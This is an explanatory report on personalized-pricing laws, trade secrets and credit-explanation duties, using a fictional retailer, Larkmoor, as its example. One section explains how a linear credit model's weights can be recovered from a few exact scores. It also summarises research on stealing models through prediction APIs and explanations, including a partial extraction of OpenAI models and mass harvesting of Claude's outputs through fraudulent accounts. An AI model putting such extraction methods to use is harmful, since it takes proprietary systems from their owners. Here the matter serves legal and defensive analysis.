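The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) describes the extent of personalized pricing as poorly understood and its effects on consumers as unclear. It cites research suggesting that consumers are less likely to benefit as personalization becomes more sophisticated. It also cites one model in which consumers can be worse off when only some companies in a market can personalize prices than when all or none can.

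### New York's disclosure law

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has applied since November 2025. A seller that uses a consumer's personal data in an algorithm to set her price must display this sentence with it:

"THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA"

The act protects people in New York who buy for personal, family or household use. It applies to sellers of any size and to nearly all goods and services. Its definition of personal data also covers information linkable to a device, so Larkmoor can't avoid the act by tracking visitors who haven't logged in.

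There are four main exemptions from using the required sentence. Insurers and financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act don't have to use it, and credit and insurance prices have their own rules. A ride-hailing company doesn't need it if it uses a passenger's location only to calculate the fare from distance and time. A company also doesn't need it when offering an existing subscriber less than the contract price.

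Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must first notify the company and give it a chance to comply. The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation. If each price shown without the required disclosure counts as a violation, 500 such prices could cost Larkmoor $500,000. Retailers have challenged the disclosure requirement on free-speech grounds.

When Larkmoor's model shows one New York visitor a pan for $120 and another the same pan for $100, both prices need the disclosure, because the model used personal data to set both. But neither visitor learns from it whether her price is high or low, or which data mattered. The visitor shown $120 might guess that she could get a lower price in a private browsing window, but the one shown $100 might leave without buying when she already had the lowest price on offer.

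### How the bans compare

| Place | Sellers and products | Discounts allowed | Enforcement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Untaxed food from stores of at least 15,000 square feet and delivery services | Promotions, loyalty and subscription prices, prices given in exchange for data | Attorney general, after 45 days to fix the violation; up to $10,000, then $25,000 for repeats | October 1, 2026 |
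| Connecticut | Consumer goods and services from retailers; delivery services | Certain discounts, loyalty programs and publicly disclosed promotions | State only; no new private right to sue | July 1, 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries, paper goods, cleaning, health, beauty and pet products | Public group discounts; opt-in loyalty programs with uniform terms | Attorney general and private lawsuits; up to $10,000, then $20,000 | August 1, 2027 |
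| New York City | Retailers and other businesses generally | Transparent discounts and loyalty programs | City consumer agency; up to $1,000 per violation | Not yet in force |

Seattle's ban, which became law in October 2026, covers only large grocery chains and starts in September 2027.

#### Maryland

Maryland's ban is the only one in force, and it still lets supermarkets personalize many prices. It prohibits using personal data to set a higher price for food, but doesn't define the normal price to compare it with. It exempts promotions, price changes meant to keep existing customers, and any price a shopper gets by agreeing to provide personal data. A store could therefore offer a shopper "your own prices" if she accepts tracking in its app.

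A second, stricter provision bars the same food retailers and delivery services from using data that identifies a protected trait, "directly or by implication", if doing so denies the shopper an advantage that others get. It covers any consumer product, not just food, and a violation depends on the effect of using the data. If a supermarket withheld a coupon from shoppers whose purchases suggested they were Muslim, it could violate this provision even if its only aim was profit. The words "by implication" could cover many proxies, though a court would have to decide whether a postal code identifies a trait or merely correlates with one.

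#### New Jersey

The New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) is stricter because it covers any price difference based on personal data, higher or lower, unless an exception applies. It has no size threshold. The act doesn't cover Larkmoor's pans, but its broad definition of "groceries and other foodstuffs" includes the dish soap and paper napkins on Larkmoor's website.

Sellers may charge different prices to reflect reasonable differences in the cost of serving people, as long as they don't change a price more than once in 24 hours. They may give genuine discounts to broad groups, such as teachers, on publicly disclosed terms. They may also run loyalty programs that people choose to join, if they disclose the benefits and how they use members' data.

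An earlier version required all loyalty members to receive "uniform pricing benefits", but legislators changed this late in the process to require only that members receive benefits under uniform terms and conditions. Larkmoor could therefore send a $5 coupon to every member who buys ten bottles of soap, even though some members will never get one. "Our software chooses your coupon" is less clearly a uniform term, because members couldn't tell what they had to do to earn one.

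If Larkmoor uses a member's purchase data to calculate a permitted discount, the act also requires it to get her consent before using that data for any other purpose, such as its credit model.

New Jersey was the first state to let shoppers sue over personalized prices, including in class actions, according to Skadden (2026). Plaintiffs can recover triple damages in qualifying cases (Morgan Lewis, *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting 'Surveillance' Pricing for Groceries*, 2026). If Larkmoor overcharged 10,000 shoppers by $2 each on soap, they would lose $20,000 and could recover $60,000 in triple damages, plus legal costs. No shopper would sue alone over $2, so the right is useful because shoppers can sue as a class. Legislators deleted a proposed minimum of $50,000 per violation for lawsuits by the attorney general.

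#### Connecticut

Connecticut's law matters more to Larkmoor because it applies to retailers of all consumer goods, including pans. According to Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026), other businesses may personalize prices, but they must display "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" or similar words when they use personal data to raise an online price. Unlike New York's notice, this one shows that the price went up.

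The legislature revised the pricing provisions soon after passing them, so it takes some care to establish exactly what they cover. Governor Ned Lamont signed the first version on May 27, 2026, and a further bill, HB 5563, on June 4. *Connecticut bans retailers from using personal data to set prices* (Dinzeo, 2026) describes the later bill as covering information from cameras, tracking technology or biometric monitoring. Browsing that Larkmoor tracks would fit that description, but a customer's past orders fit less clearly because Larkmoor would have them without tracking anyone. Consumer Reports lists browsing history, real-time location and inferred income as examples of the data at issue, and considers the law an improvement on Maryland's.

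#### New York City and the undecided state bills

New York City's bill covers the broadest range of goods. Mayor Zohran Mamdani celebrated its passage, so a veto is unlikely. Grace Gedye, a Consumer Reports policy analyst who worked on the bill, told Smalley that companies forced to change their pricing for the city might do so nationwide. That seems plausible for a small seller like Larkmoor, for which one national pricing system might be cheaper than several local ones.

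The New York State legislature passed its own ban in June 2026, but it is not yet law. On November 19, Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding whether to sign it (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). On December 1, the Business Council of New York State was still urging a veto (Bolt, 2026, *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*). Supporters worry that Hochul could sign the bill but weaken it with an amendment.

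California lawmakers were considering a comparable bill in July. It does not appear to have become law, since Smalley's mid-November account of state bans listed only Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey. California's two-year legislative session has ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill. In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis vetoed similar legislation in June.

### The FTC's case against secret personalization

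The FTC's proposed policy of August 19, 2026, applies where shoppers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price. A company that personalizes prices in such a market should clearly disclose that the price is personalized, on what basis, and using what types of data.

For its *deception* argument, the agency relies on an established test, under which a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. A consumer viewing a product page assumes that others see the same price, so a seller that says nothing can mislead her as much as one that makes a false statement. The information matters because, if she knew the price was set for her, she could compare other shops, use a private browser or decide not to buy.

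*Unfairness* instead requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC treats the higher price as the injury and argues that shoppers can't avoid it if they don't know about it. It acknowledges that personalization may have benefits but argues that companies could achieve them without secrecy. The agency therefore doesn't have to decide whether personalized pricing does more good than harm overall, which the research couldn't settle.

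In the FTC's view, telling a shopper that her price is "specially selected" would likely be misleading because it omits the reason for the price. An acceptable notice could explain that the price reflects the company's estimate of what she would pay, based on her past purchases through the same account. A company must also have proper consent to use the data. If Larkmoor buys browsing records from a broker without checking that people agreed to this use, a clear notice beside the price may not be enough.

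The proposal gives examples of secret pricing that would raise concerns:

- a grocery chain that charges more for milk because several children live in the customer's home
- a hotel that charges more because a guest seems to be traveling to a funeral
- a ride-hailing company that charges more because the user has no rival apps on her phone

The last example is close to Larkmoor's model, which charges more to shoppers who seem unlikely to look elsewhere. In another example, a retailer raises its online price when a shopper is already in the store or parking lot. Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a California lawsuit over prices that changed with a shopper's location.

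A weakness of the deception argument is that it depends on what shoppers expect. People may already expect airline fares to vary with personal data, so the duty to disclose may be weaker there. The argument could also weaken in retail if enough retailers personalize prices and the public gets used to it. The unfairness argument would be less affected, because a shopper who suspects that her price is personal still can't correct or avoid data she doesn't know about. The FTC takes no position on whether some personalized prices are unfair even with full disclosure.

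The comment period on the policy ended on September 18, according to the Southwest Ledger's *FTC seeks public comment on personalized pricing* (2026), and the FTC had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. Even a final policy would not bind companies, but it could influence private lawsuits. Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues (2026) point out in *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* that many state consumer-protection laws use Section 5 as a guide to what is unfair or deceptive, and that consumers can generally sue under those laws.

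The FTC is also collecting better evidence. On October 28, it ordered Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart to explain how they set prices. The ride-hailing and delivery companies must also explain how they calculate workers' pay. The agency wants to know whether prices vary with loyalty membership or an algorithm's analysis of personal data, according to Smalley's *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (2026).

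Unlike the 2024 orders, these orders went to companies that may use the tools, so the answers could show what happens to real prices. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order, so the first replies are due around mid-December. The FTC can issue such orders without suspecting a violation, and it has not accused any of the nine companies of breaking the law.

### A coupon for shoppers who might leave

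Suppose Larkmoor lists a pan at $120 for everyone. When its model predicts that a shopper is about to buy from a rival, the website offers her a $20 coupon marked "A special offer for you". Larkmoor says nothing about how it chose her.

The coupon would violate New York's disclosure law without the required sentence, because an algorithm used the shopper's personal data to set the $100 price. The law applies to price reductions as well as increases. Larkmoor should also display the sentence to shoppers who get no coupon, since the model used their data to set their price at $120.

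Under the FTC's proposal, "a special offer for you" has the same defect as "specially selected", because the shopper may think Larkmoor is rewarding her loyalty when it is responding to her visits to other websites. Faegre Drinker's *Different Shoppers, Different Prices* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't draw a boundary between legitimate loyalty discounts and exploitative personalization, so Larkmoor can't be sure that a coupon is safe just because it lowers the price. Larkmoor would be at greater legal risk if almost nobody paid $120, because the FTC has long treated a discount from an inflated, fictitious price as deceptive, whether or not the seller uses personal data.

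New York City and Connecticut could treat the coupon differently once their bans start. The city allows discounts that are "legitimate and transparent", and a coupon with secret criteria probably isn't transparent. Connecticut exempts certain discounts, so Larkmoor would have a better argument there, especially if $120 is a genuine price that many shoppers pay.

Now suppose the coupon takes $5 off a $30 case of dish soap. New Jersey's ban would apply, and the coupon would probably violate it, because "shoppers our model expects to lose" isn't a publicly disclosed group like teachers or veterans, and Larkmoor isn't offering the coupon through a loyalty program. Maryland's law would allow a large supermarket to offer a similar coupon for cereal, because it exempts promotions and other price changes related to keeping customers.

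Larkmoor could avoid most of these problems by offering $20 off to anyone who joins a free club, with the terms on its website. Price-conscious shoppers would be the most likely to sign up, so the club would partly replace the model without predicting anything about anyone. But New York's law has no general exemption for loyalty programs. If software checks a shopper's membership before showing her price, Larkmoor would be safer including the disclosure sentence.

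### Whether bans would end discounts

Business groups argue that the bans will cost shoppers money. The trade association NetChoice (2026) told New Jersey legislators that their bill would ban tools that help retailers lower prices and reduce waste, and would threaten loyalty programs that families rely on. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, warned that some loyalty programs, coupons and customer-specific discounts could end. In New York, the Business Council has started a six-figure campaign making a similar argument.

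This argument is partly wrong. New Jersey's ban doesn't affect a grocer that marks down milk near its expiration date for everyone, because that markdown doesn't need personal data. The ban also expressly allows loyalty programs. Attorney General Letitia James's office, which helped write New York's bill, disputes the Business Council's claim that the bill would stop certain discounts.

The objection has more force for individual offers like Larkmoor's coupon. Whether a ban on them helps or hurts shoppers depends on the single price the company would charge instead. Take the pan that costs Larkmoor $60, with the same odds as before: half of all shoppers would buy it at $100, but at $120 only 40 percent of loyal shoppers and 25 percent of comparison shoppers would. The table gives the expected profit from 100 visitors:

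| Visitors | Everyone pays $100 | Everyone pays $120 | Loyal shoppers pay $120, others $100 | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 loyal, 30 comparing | $2,000 | $2,130 | $2,280 | Comparison shoppers' price rises to $120 |
| 30 loyal, 70 comparing | $2,000 | $1,770 | $2,120 | Loyal shoppers' price falls to $100 |

In the first row, the business groups are right. Larkmoor's best single price is $120, so a ban would take away a real discount and help nobody. In the second row, the best single price is $100, so the "discount" is a $20 surcharge on loyal shoppers, and a ban would remove it. The website shows the same two prices in both cases, so a regulator can't tell a discount from a surcharge by looking at them.

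In *New Jersey Testimony in Support of A4085, the Fair Price Protection Act*, the privacy advocacy group EPIC accepts that discounts and loyalty programs can benefit consumers but warns that they can also disguise surveillance pricing. It fears that even New Jersey's exceptions would leave a loophole.

The condition that discounts have public terms is sensible because nobody has to work out what the single price would have been. Shoppers can see what earns the lower price and decide whether to qualify. But people who would have received an unadvertised coupon lose that discount if they won't join a club to get one. Maryland avoids this by allowing unadvertised coupons, but a supermarket there can then raise its list price and send coupons to everyone except the shoppers it expects to pay in full.

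## Required explanations and the protection of proprietary models

Larkmoor can publish the terms of a discount club without revealing much. Explaining a pricing or credit model is riskier, because the model may lose its value if competitors learn how it works. Trade-secret law protects that kind of information, and Colorado and California let companies leave trade secrets out of their explanations. Federal credit law has no such exception, so Larkmoor can't refuse to explain a credit decision because its software is proprietary.

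A rejected applicant needs to know which facts counted against her. A company can usually tell her without revealing the exact weights, which a competitor would want.

### What counts as a trade secret

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects almost any kind of business or technical information if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. The owner can sue someone who obtains the secret by theft, deception or breach of a duty of confidence, but not someone who discovers it independently or by lawful reverse engineering.

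State definitions of a trade secret vary slightly. California's Civil Code has the same two conditions but doesn't mention whether others could readily work out the secret, and Section 89916.5 of the state's Education Code repeats its wording. A guide from ALFA International, a network of law firms, cites a survey that found California's act tends to protect a wider range of information than the federal act. Colorado's definition covers secret, valuable business information that the owner has tried to restrict to selected people.

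A trade secret's value has to come from keeping the information from people who could profit by it. If Larkmoor hides the postal-code input in its credit model only because it fears a discrimination claim, that fear does not by itself make the input a trade secret. *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (Graves and Katyal, 2021) argues that companies increasingly use trade-secret law for open-ended concealment, not just to stop others from taking their secrets. It finds such claims in civil and criminal cases and in disputes over public records.

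Some parts of Larkmoor's credit model have a better claim to protection than others:

| Part of the model | Likely a trade secret? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Someone may be able to calculate them from scores |
| Source code | Yes, if Larkmoor wrote it | Much of the program may be public, open-source software |
| Training data | Yes, as a collection | Each buyer knows its own payment record |
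| List of inputs | Doubtful for common inputs, possible for unusual ones | Most lenders use payment history, and refusal letters name inputs |
| The 30 percent cut-off | Possibly | Approvals and refusals show roughly where it is |
| One applicant's score | Doubtful | It is of little use to a competitor |

A company that claims a trade secret has to define what separates it from publicly known information, as Farella Braun + Martel's *Why Distinguishing Trade Secrets From Public Knowledge Matters* explains. Describing the secret only as "our algorithm" is too vague. In a California lawsuit over a stolen secret, the owner must identify the secret with reasonable particularity before it can demand the other side's documents.

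In a 2022 opinion on the state's privacy law, California's attorney general concluded that a company must show consumers the inferences it has drawn about them if they ask, but doesn't have to reveal the algorithm that produced them. A company that claims an inference is itself a trade secret must prove that it is.

### How disclosure ends protection

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that an owner loses its property right in a secret by revealing it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Mara Quinn, the caterer whom Larkmoor refused credit, has no such duty, so she can post Larkmoor's letter online or show it to a rival wholesaler.

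Larkmoor loses secrecy only for what the letter reveals. If the letter lists late invoices and the payment records of nearby businesses, Larkmoor can no longer treat its use of those inputs as secret, but the model's weights remain protected. Similarly, a bank that publishes a patent application for a method of computing reasons gives up the secrecy of that method, but not of the credit model it explains.

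Larkmoor doesn't lose trade secret protection by showing the weights to employees, contractors or outside auditors who have agreed to keep them confidential. It should also limit who can open the files, because a court may find that it didn't take reasonable measures to keep the formula secret if every salesperson could download it.

### What each law lets a company withhold

| Law | What the company must explain | Trade-secret exception | Must it disclose that it withheld something? |
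|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's ADMT act, for deployers | The decision and the model's role; on request, the model's name and the data used | Yes | Yes, to the applicant |
| Colorado's ADMT act, for developers | The system's uses, limits and training data, and what deployers need for their own notices | Yes | Yes, to the deployer |
| California's ADMT rules | How the model works; on request, its logic and the outcome for that person | Yes | The exception itself does not require it |
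| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The specific principal reasons | No | Not applicable |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | The source of the report, and any credit score with its key factors | No comparable exception for creditors | Not applicable |
| FTC's proposed pricing policy | That a price is personalized, on what basis and from what types of data | No | Not applicable |

#### Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly did not specify how detailed the notice about withheld information has to be, so one sentence might be enough.

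The exception applies to the act's section on notices and explanations. The section on correcting data and human review doesn't include it, so Larkmoor couldn't use it to refuse Quinn a review. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind her score, but the act doesn't require Larkmoor to disclose "proprietary source code, model weights, or other trade secrets" for this purpose. That wording suggests legislators thought a company could share the principal factors without giving up its secrets.

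#### California

California added exceptions to its explanation requirements after businesses asked for them. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons*, "a business is not required to include trade secrets" when it explains how its technology works. It may also leave out certain information about security, fraud prevention and safety. These exceptions apply to the explanation in the advance notice and to the model's logic and outcome in the response to an access request. They don't cover the model's purpose, which Larkmoor must always disclose.

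The California Privacy Protection Agency says that a business may include the model's parameters in its answer to an access request, but doesn't require it to. If Quinn lived in California, Larkmoor could therefore explain her score without disclosing the weights of 4, −0.2 and 5.

Consumer Reports (2025) urged the agency to remove the trade-secret protections from both the notice and the right of access. The agency kept them in the final rules, which the state approved on September 22, 2025 (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). Protecting a model's weights is reasonable, but a company could claim that an ordinary list of inputs is secret, and an applicant would struggle to challenge that claim. Colorado's requirement that companies say when they have withheld information is a useful safeguard, and California could have added it at little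 cost to businesses.

#### Federal credit and pricing law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects models in a different way, by asking for the main factors behind a refusal but not their weights.

That duty also weakens some trade-secret claims under state law. If federal law lets Quinn get Larkmoor's principal reasons by writing a letter, Larkmoor can hardly withhold them in Colorado as a trade secret.

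The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a credit bureau leave risk scores out of the file it shows a consumer, but a creditor's refusal notice must include any credit score the creditor used.

The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) calls for disclosure of "the basis for that personalization". This doesn't seem to mean the pricing formula, because Larkmoor could copy the agency's example of an adequate notice without revealing any of its model's weights.

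A company explaining such a price would have to admit that it charges some people more because it expects them to pay more. Many companies might prefer to hide that, but competitors could probably guess it, so it's a weak candidate for trade secret protection. The FTC compares its approach to credit-reporting and state insurance laws, which already make companies explain some higher prices.

### How much an explanation reveals

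Exact scores can reveal an entire formula. Suppose a rival wholesaler knows which three inputs Larkmoor's credit model uses and obtains the scores of four applicants. It can convert each score p back into the model's total, z, by calculating ln(p / (1 − p)):

| Applicant | Invoices paid late | Years in business | Late payers nearby | Score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0 | 0% | 18.24% | −1.5 |
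| B | 50% | 0 | 0% | 62.25% | 0.5 |
| C | 0% | 5 | 0% | 7.59% | −2.5 |
| D | 0% | 0 | 10% | 26.89% | −1.0 |

Applicant A gives the constant, −1.5. Each of the others differs from A in one input, so the rival can divide the change in z by the change in that input:

- Late invoices: (0.5 + 1.5) / 0.5 = 4
- Years in business: (−2.5 + 1.5) / 5 = −0.2
- Late payers nearby: (−1.0 + 1.5) / 0.1 = 5

A linear score with n inputs has n weights and a constant, so a rival can recover them all from n + 1 exact scores, provided the applicants' inputs give independent equations. Two applicants with identical inputs, for example, would give the same equation twice.

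Rounding doesn't protect the formula much in this example. If Larkmoor rounded the scores to whole percentages, the rival would calculate weights of about 4.0, −0.19 and 5.2. Reporting scores in bands works better. If applicants learned only whether their risk was below 20 percent, between 20 and 30, or higher, many different formulas would fit their results.

The rival also needs to know each applicant's inputs, and Larkmoor calculates one of these, the share of nearby late payers, from its own records, which partly protects the model. But three suitable applicants from the same postal code would still reveal the weights for late invoices and years in business, because their neighborhood figure would be the same and would become part of the constant.

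#### Reasons and near misses

A list of reasons reveals much less. If Quinn's letter lists late invoices and nearby late payers, a rival learns that those factors hurt her more than her short trading history did. Many different sets of weights could produce the same letter, so the rival can't tell by how much. It also doesn't learn which applicants Larkmoor compared her with.

Telling people what would have changed the result, as Minnesota requires in some cases, can reveal more about the model. Quinn would have reached the 30 percent cut-off if she had paid about 21.3 percent of her invoices late instead of 25 percent. That figure gives a rival one exact point on the boundary between approval and refusal. With three inputs, a rival can work out the whole boundary from three suitable points, even if Larkmoor never discloses a score. An answer such as "one fewer late invoice out of 12 would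 have been enough" is less precise but just as useful to Quinn.

#### What researchers have reconstructed

Tramèr and colleagues (2016) demonstrated these attacks on commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They copied an income-prediction model on Amazon's service with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. Copying a decision tree on BigML, trained on German credit data, took 1,150 queries and less than 11 minutes. Hiding the exact probabilities made the attacks harder but did not prevent them.

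Some explanations make a model easier to copy. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2019) studies explanations that show how much a small change in each input would alter the score. For a linear model, one such explanation reveals every weight.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) extended this research to models made of many decision trees, which lenders often use. With the method in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, someone can repeatedly request the smallest change that would alter a result and eventually build a copy that gives the same answer as the original in every case.

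Large language models are much harder to reconstruct. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack that recovered only the final layers of two older OpenAI models, for less than $20. OpenAI then restricted the feature that the attack had used.

Competitors can also imitate a model's behavior without recovering its weights. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models.

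These attacks required many answers, often to carefully chosen questions, while a rejected applicant usually gets one explanation of her own case. Larkmoor would take a far greater risk by putting a tool on its website that instantly gave an exact score for any figures a visitor entered. It can reduce the risk by checking that applicants are real businesses and limiting repeat applications.

Trade-secret law may also help against large-scale copying. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a competitor used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A rival that submitted fake credit applications to Larkmoor would be in a worse position, because it would also have used deception.

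### A vendor that won't explain its score

Larkmoor replaces its own credit model with one from Fernley Analytics, a fictional vendor. Fernley scores each applicant from 0 to 100 but won't explain how, because it considers its method a trade secret. Quinn scores 41, below Larkmoor's pass mark of 50, and asks in writing for the reasons.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, neither a vendor's secrecy nor a model's complexity excuses a creditor from giving the required explanation. Larkmoor can't lawfully answer Quinn unless it finds out which factors lowered the score.

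Colorado's act is more lenient on one point, because Larkmoor has to disclose the model's name and the types and sources of data only to the extent that Fernley supplies that information as the act requires. Larkmoor still has to describe the decision and the part the score played. Fernley has to tell Larkmoor if it withholds information that Larkmoor needs for its Colorado notices, but that warning doesn't provide the missing reasons. Fernley could therefore comply with Colorado's act and still leave Larkmoor in breach of federal credit law.

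Larkmoor may be able to work out the reasons by testing the score. It could resubmit Quinn's application several times, each time changing one detail to match a typical approved applicant. Say her score rises from 41 to 54 with fewer late invoices, to 48 with a different postal code and to 46 with a longer trading history. Late invoices would then be the main reason, followed by location. This method takes three extra queries for each refusal and can miss factors that matter only in combination.

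Larkmoor can't run the test if Fernley adds its own data, such as records from a broker, because Larkmoor can't change inputs it never sees. In that case only Fernley can produce accurate reasons. If Fernley gathers information about individuals and sells it for credit decisions, it may also be a consumer reporting agency, with its own duties to disclose files and investigate errors.

Many software licenses prohibit reverse engineering, which could include this kind of test. Larkmoor should settle the issue before it signs, when it can still choose another vendor. The contract should require Fernley to:

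- supply specific reasons with every score below the pass mark
- identify its data sources and give notice before it changes the model
- keep enough records to reproduce a score for at least three years
- let Larkmoor run tests and disclose whatever the law requires, despite any confidentiality clause
- let an independent expert inspect the model in confidence

If Fernley won't give reasons and testing can't reveal them, Larkmoor shouldn't use the score to refuse credit. A federal court in Texas took a similar approach in 2017, when Houston teachers challenged performance scores from a vendor whose formula even the school district couldn't see. The judge let the teachers' due-process claim continue and reasoned that the right remedy for an unfair secret score was to drop the policy and leave the vendor's trade secret intact. The Constitution's due-process guarantee applied because the district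 was a public employer, so it wouldn't bind Larkmoor, but the remedy makes as much sense for a private company.

### Showing a model to regulators and courts

A company can explain more to an official or an expert than to the public, as long as the recipient has to keep the information confidential.

#### Regulators

California's privacy agency and attorney general can each demand a company's full risk assessment, and Larkmoor would have to provide its own within 30 days. They might not get the model's weights, because the privacy statute's risk-assessment requirement does not oblige a business to reveal trade secrets.

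In California, a business must give local officials its inventory of hazardous materials even if it believes the inventory contains a trade secret, and the officials must then protect that information, according to the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack. The same approach would suit automated decisions, since an official could check whether a claim of secrecy was genuine without revealing the model to competitors. Companies might object that agencies suffer leaks, which is a real risk that justifies restricting access and securing the files but doesn't justify leaving the claim unchecked.

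The federal trade-secret act also protects anyone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If a Larkmoor analyst believed that a manager had added the postal code to exclude Latino owners, she could show the formula to the attorney general's office in confidence, regardless of the terms of her confidentiality agreement.

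#### Public-records requests

Information in a government file may be open to a public-records request, but most public-records laws exempt trade secrets. The federal Freedom of Information Act also exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a company doesn't have to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm for this exemption to apply. In that case, it was enough that the companies normally kept the data private and the government had promised to do the same.

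The self-driving car company Waymo used California's exemption after someone requested records the company had filed with state regulators. *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information Provided to State Agencies* reports that a judge accepted Waymo's detailed declarations explaining why each redaction was necessary. California law lets an owner keep a trade secret private unless secrecy would tend to "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice", and the judge saw no evidence that it would.

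The decision gives other companies only modest support. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) reports that the person who wanted the records never tried to intervene, which appears to have been a key factor. A civil-rights group with statistics on Larkmoor's refusals could make a much stronger argument about injustice. Larkmoor should mark the confidential parts of anything it files and be ready to explain why each is valuable to competitors.

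#### Protective orders

A federal judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees a trade secret and how they may use it. If Tran Metalworks sued Larkmoor over the neighborhood deduction that made it lose its place as a supplier, the judge could let Tran's lawyers and expert, but not its owners, inspect the supplier model. The expert could then rerun the scores. Trade secrets have no absolute protection from disclosure in federal court, so Larkmoor would struggle to withhold the model if it was central to the case.

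This remedy is expensive and available only after Tran survives a motion to dismiss. An expert who worked 60 hours at $400 an hour would cost $24,000, more than many small suppliers lose when a customer drops them. Protective orders keep secrets safe during a lawsuit, but they can't replace an explanation that helps someone decide whether to sue.

### The free-speech objection

Companies also argue that some disclosure laws violate the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. Courts usually give the government more freedom to require factual statements in advertising and sales than to require other kinds of speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can generally require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its products or services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

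The National Retail Federation challenged New York's pricing disclosure requirement under the First Amendment in *National Retail Federation v. James*. It argued that the required sentence about an algorithm using personal data was misleading and made ordinary discounts sound sinister. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case under *Zauderer* in October 2025, and the federation appealed to the Second Circuit.

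Rakoff's ruling is persuasive because the disclosure is literally true whenever the law requires it. The federation is right that shoppers may assume the algorithm raised their price even when it lowered it, but a store can add a truthful explanation, such as "you received a $5 loyalty discount", next to the required words.

Connecticut's future notice could be harder to defend because it describes the price as *increased*. A seller with no standard price could just as plausibly call the same difference a discount, so the statement is less clearly factual.

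Laws that require companies to express an opinion are even more vulnerable to challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. California also requires companies to judge possible harms in their risk assessments for automated decisions, so a business might bring a similar challenge. That challenge would be weaker because these assessments concern how a company uses personal data, not what people say or read online.

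The reasons for a credit decision are safer to disclose than either. They explain a decision the creditor has already made, and the applicant needs them to correct an error or apply again.

### The property objection

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. *Monsanto* held that trade secrets can count as property, so a law that forces a company to publish one may be a taking.

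That case concerned data that pesticide makers gave to federal regulators. The Supreme Court found a possible taking where the government had promised confidentiality and later used or revealed the data. It found no taking where companies submitted data knowing that the law allowed disclosure, because they had no reasonable expectation of secrecy. By that reasoning, a lender has little basis for claiming that its reasons for refusing credit are its property, since creditors have had to provide such reasons for about 50 years.

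*PhRMA v. Stolfi* was a challenge to an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report information about large price increases. Manufacturers can label information as a trade secret, but the state may publish it if the public interest requires. A trial judge ruled for the manufacturers in 2024 on free-speech and property grounds. The Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2025, rejecting the claim that the law was on its face a taking of trade secrets. That ruling makes it harder to strike down a disclosure law before the state has published anyone's secrets, though a manufacturer could still object to the release of a particular secret.

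The AI company xAI has made similar claims in *X.AI v. Bonta*, its challenge to a California law that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. The law has applied since January 1, 2026, and has no general trade-secret exception. xAI argues that the summary would help competitors and that the requirement compels speech. California answers that the law requires only a high-level description.

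In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed, partly because it had described its supposed secrets too generally. The ruling was preliminary, so xAI could still win with more specific evidence, for example by showing that it had found a data source that its competitors didn't know about and that even a brief summary would reveal. The law doesn't apply to Larkmoor's credit model, which predicts late payments and doesn't generate text or images.

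The property argument is weakest against Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions, because both let companies withhold trade secrets. It would be much stronger against a law that made Larkmoor publish its weights. Even then, the usual remedy for a taking is payment, so a company that won might be paid the value of its trade secret without having its secrecy restored.

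## Testing for bias under limits on sensitive data

A company needs some information about race to measure a racial disparity, though it can explain a credit refusal without knowing the applicant's race. Federal credit rules generally stop Larkmoor from asking restaurant owners their race, and state privacy laws restrict racial data about household shoppers. But Massachusetts has treated a lender's failure to test its models as a violation. A company that never measures its disparities is also unlikely to look for a fairer model.

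### When a creditor may ask about race

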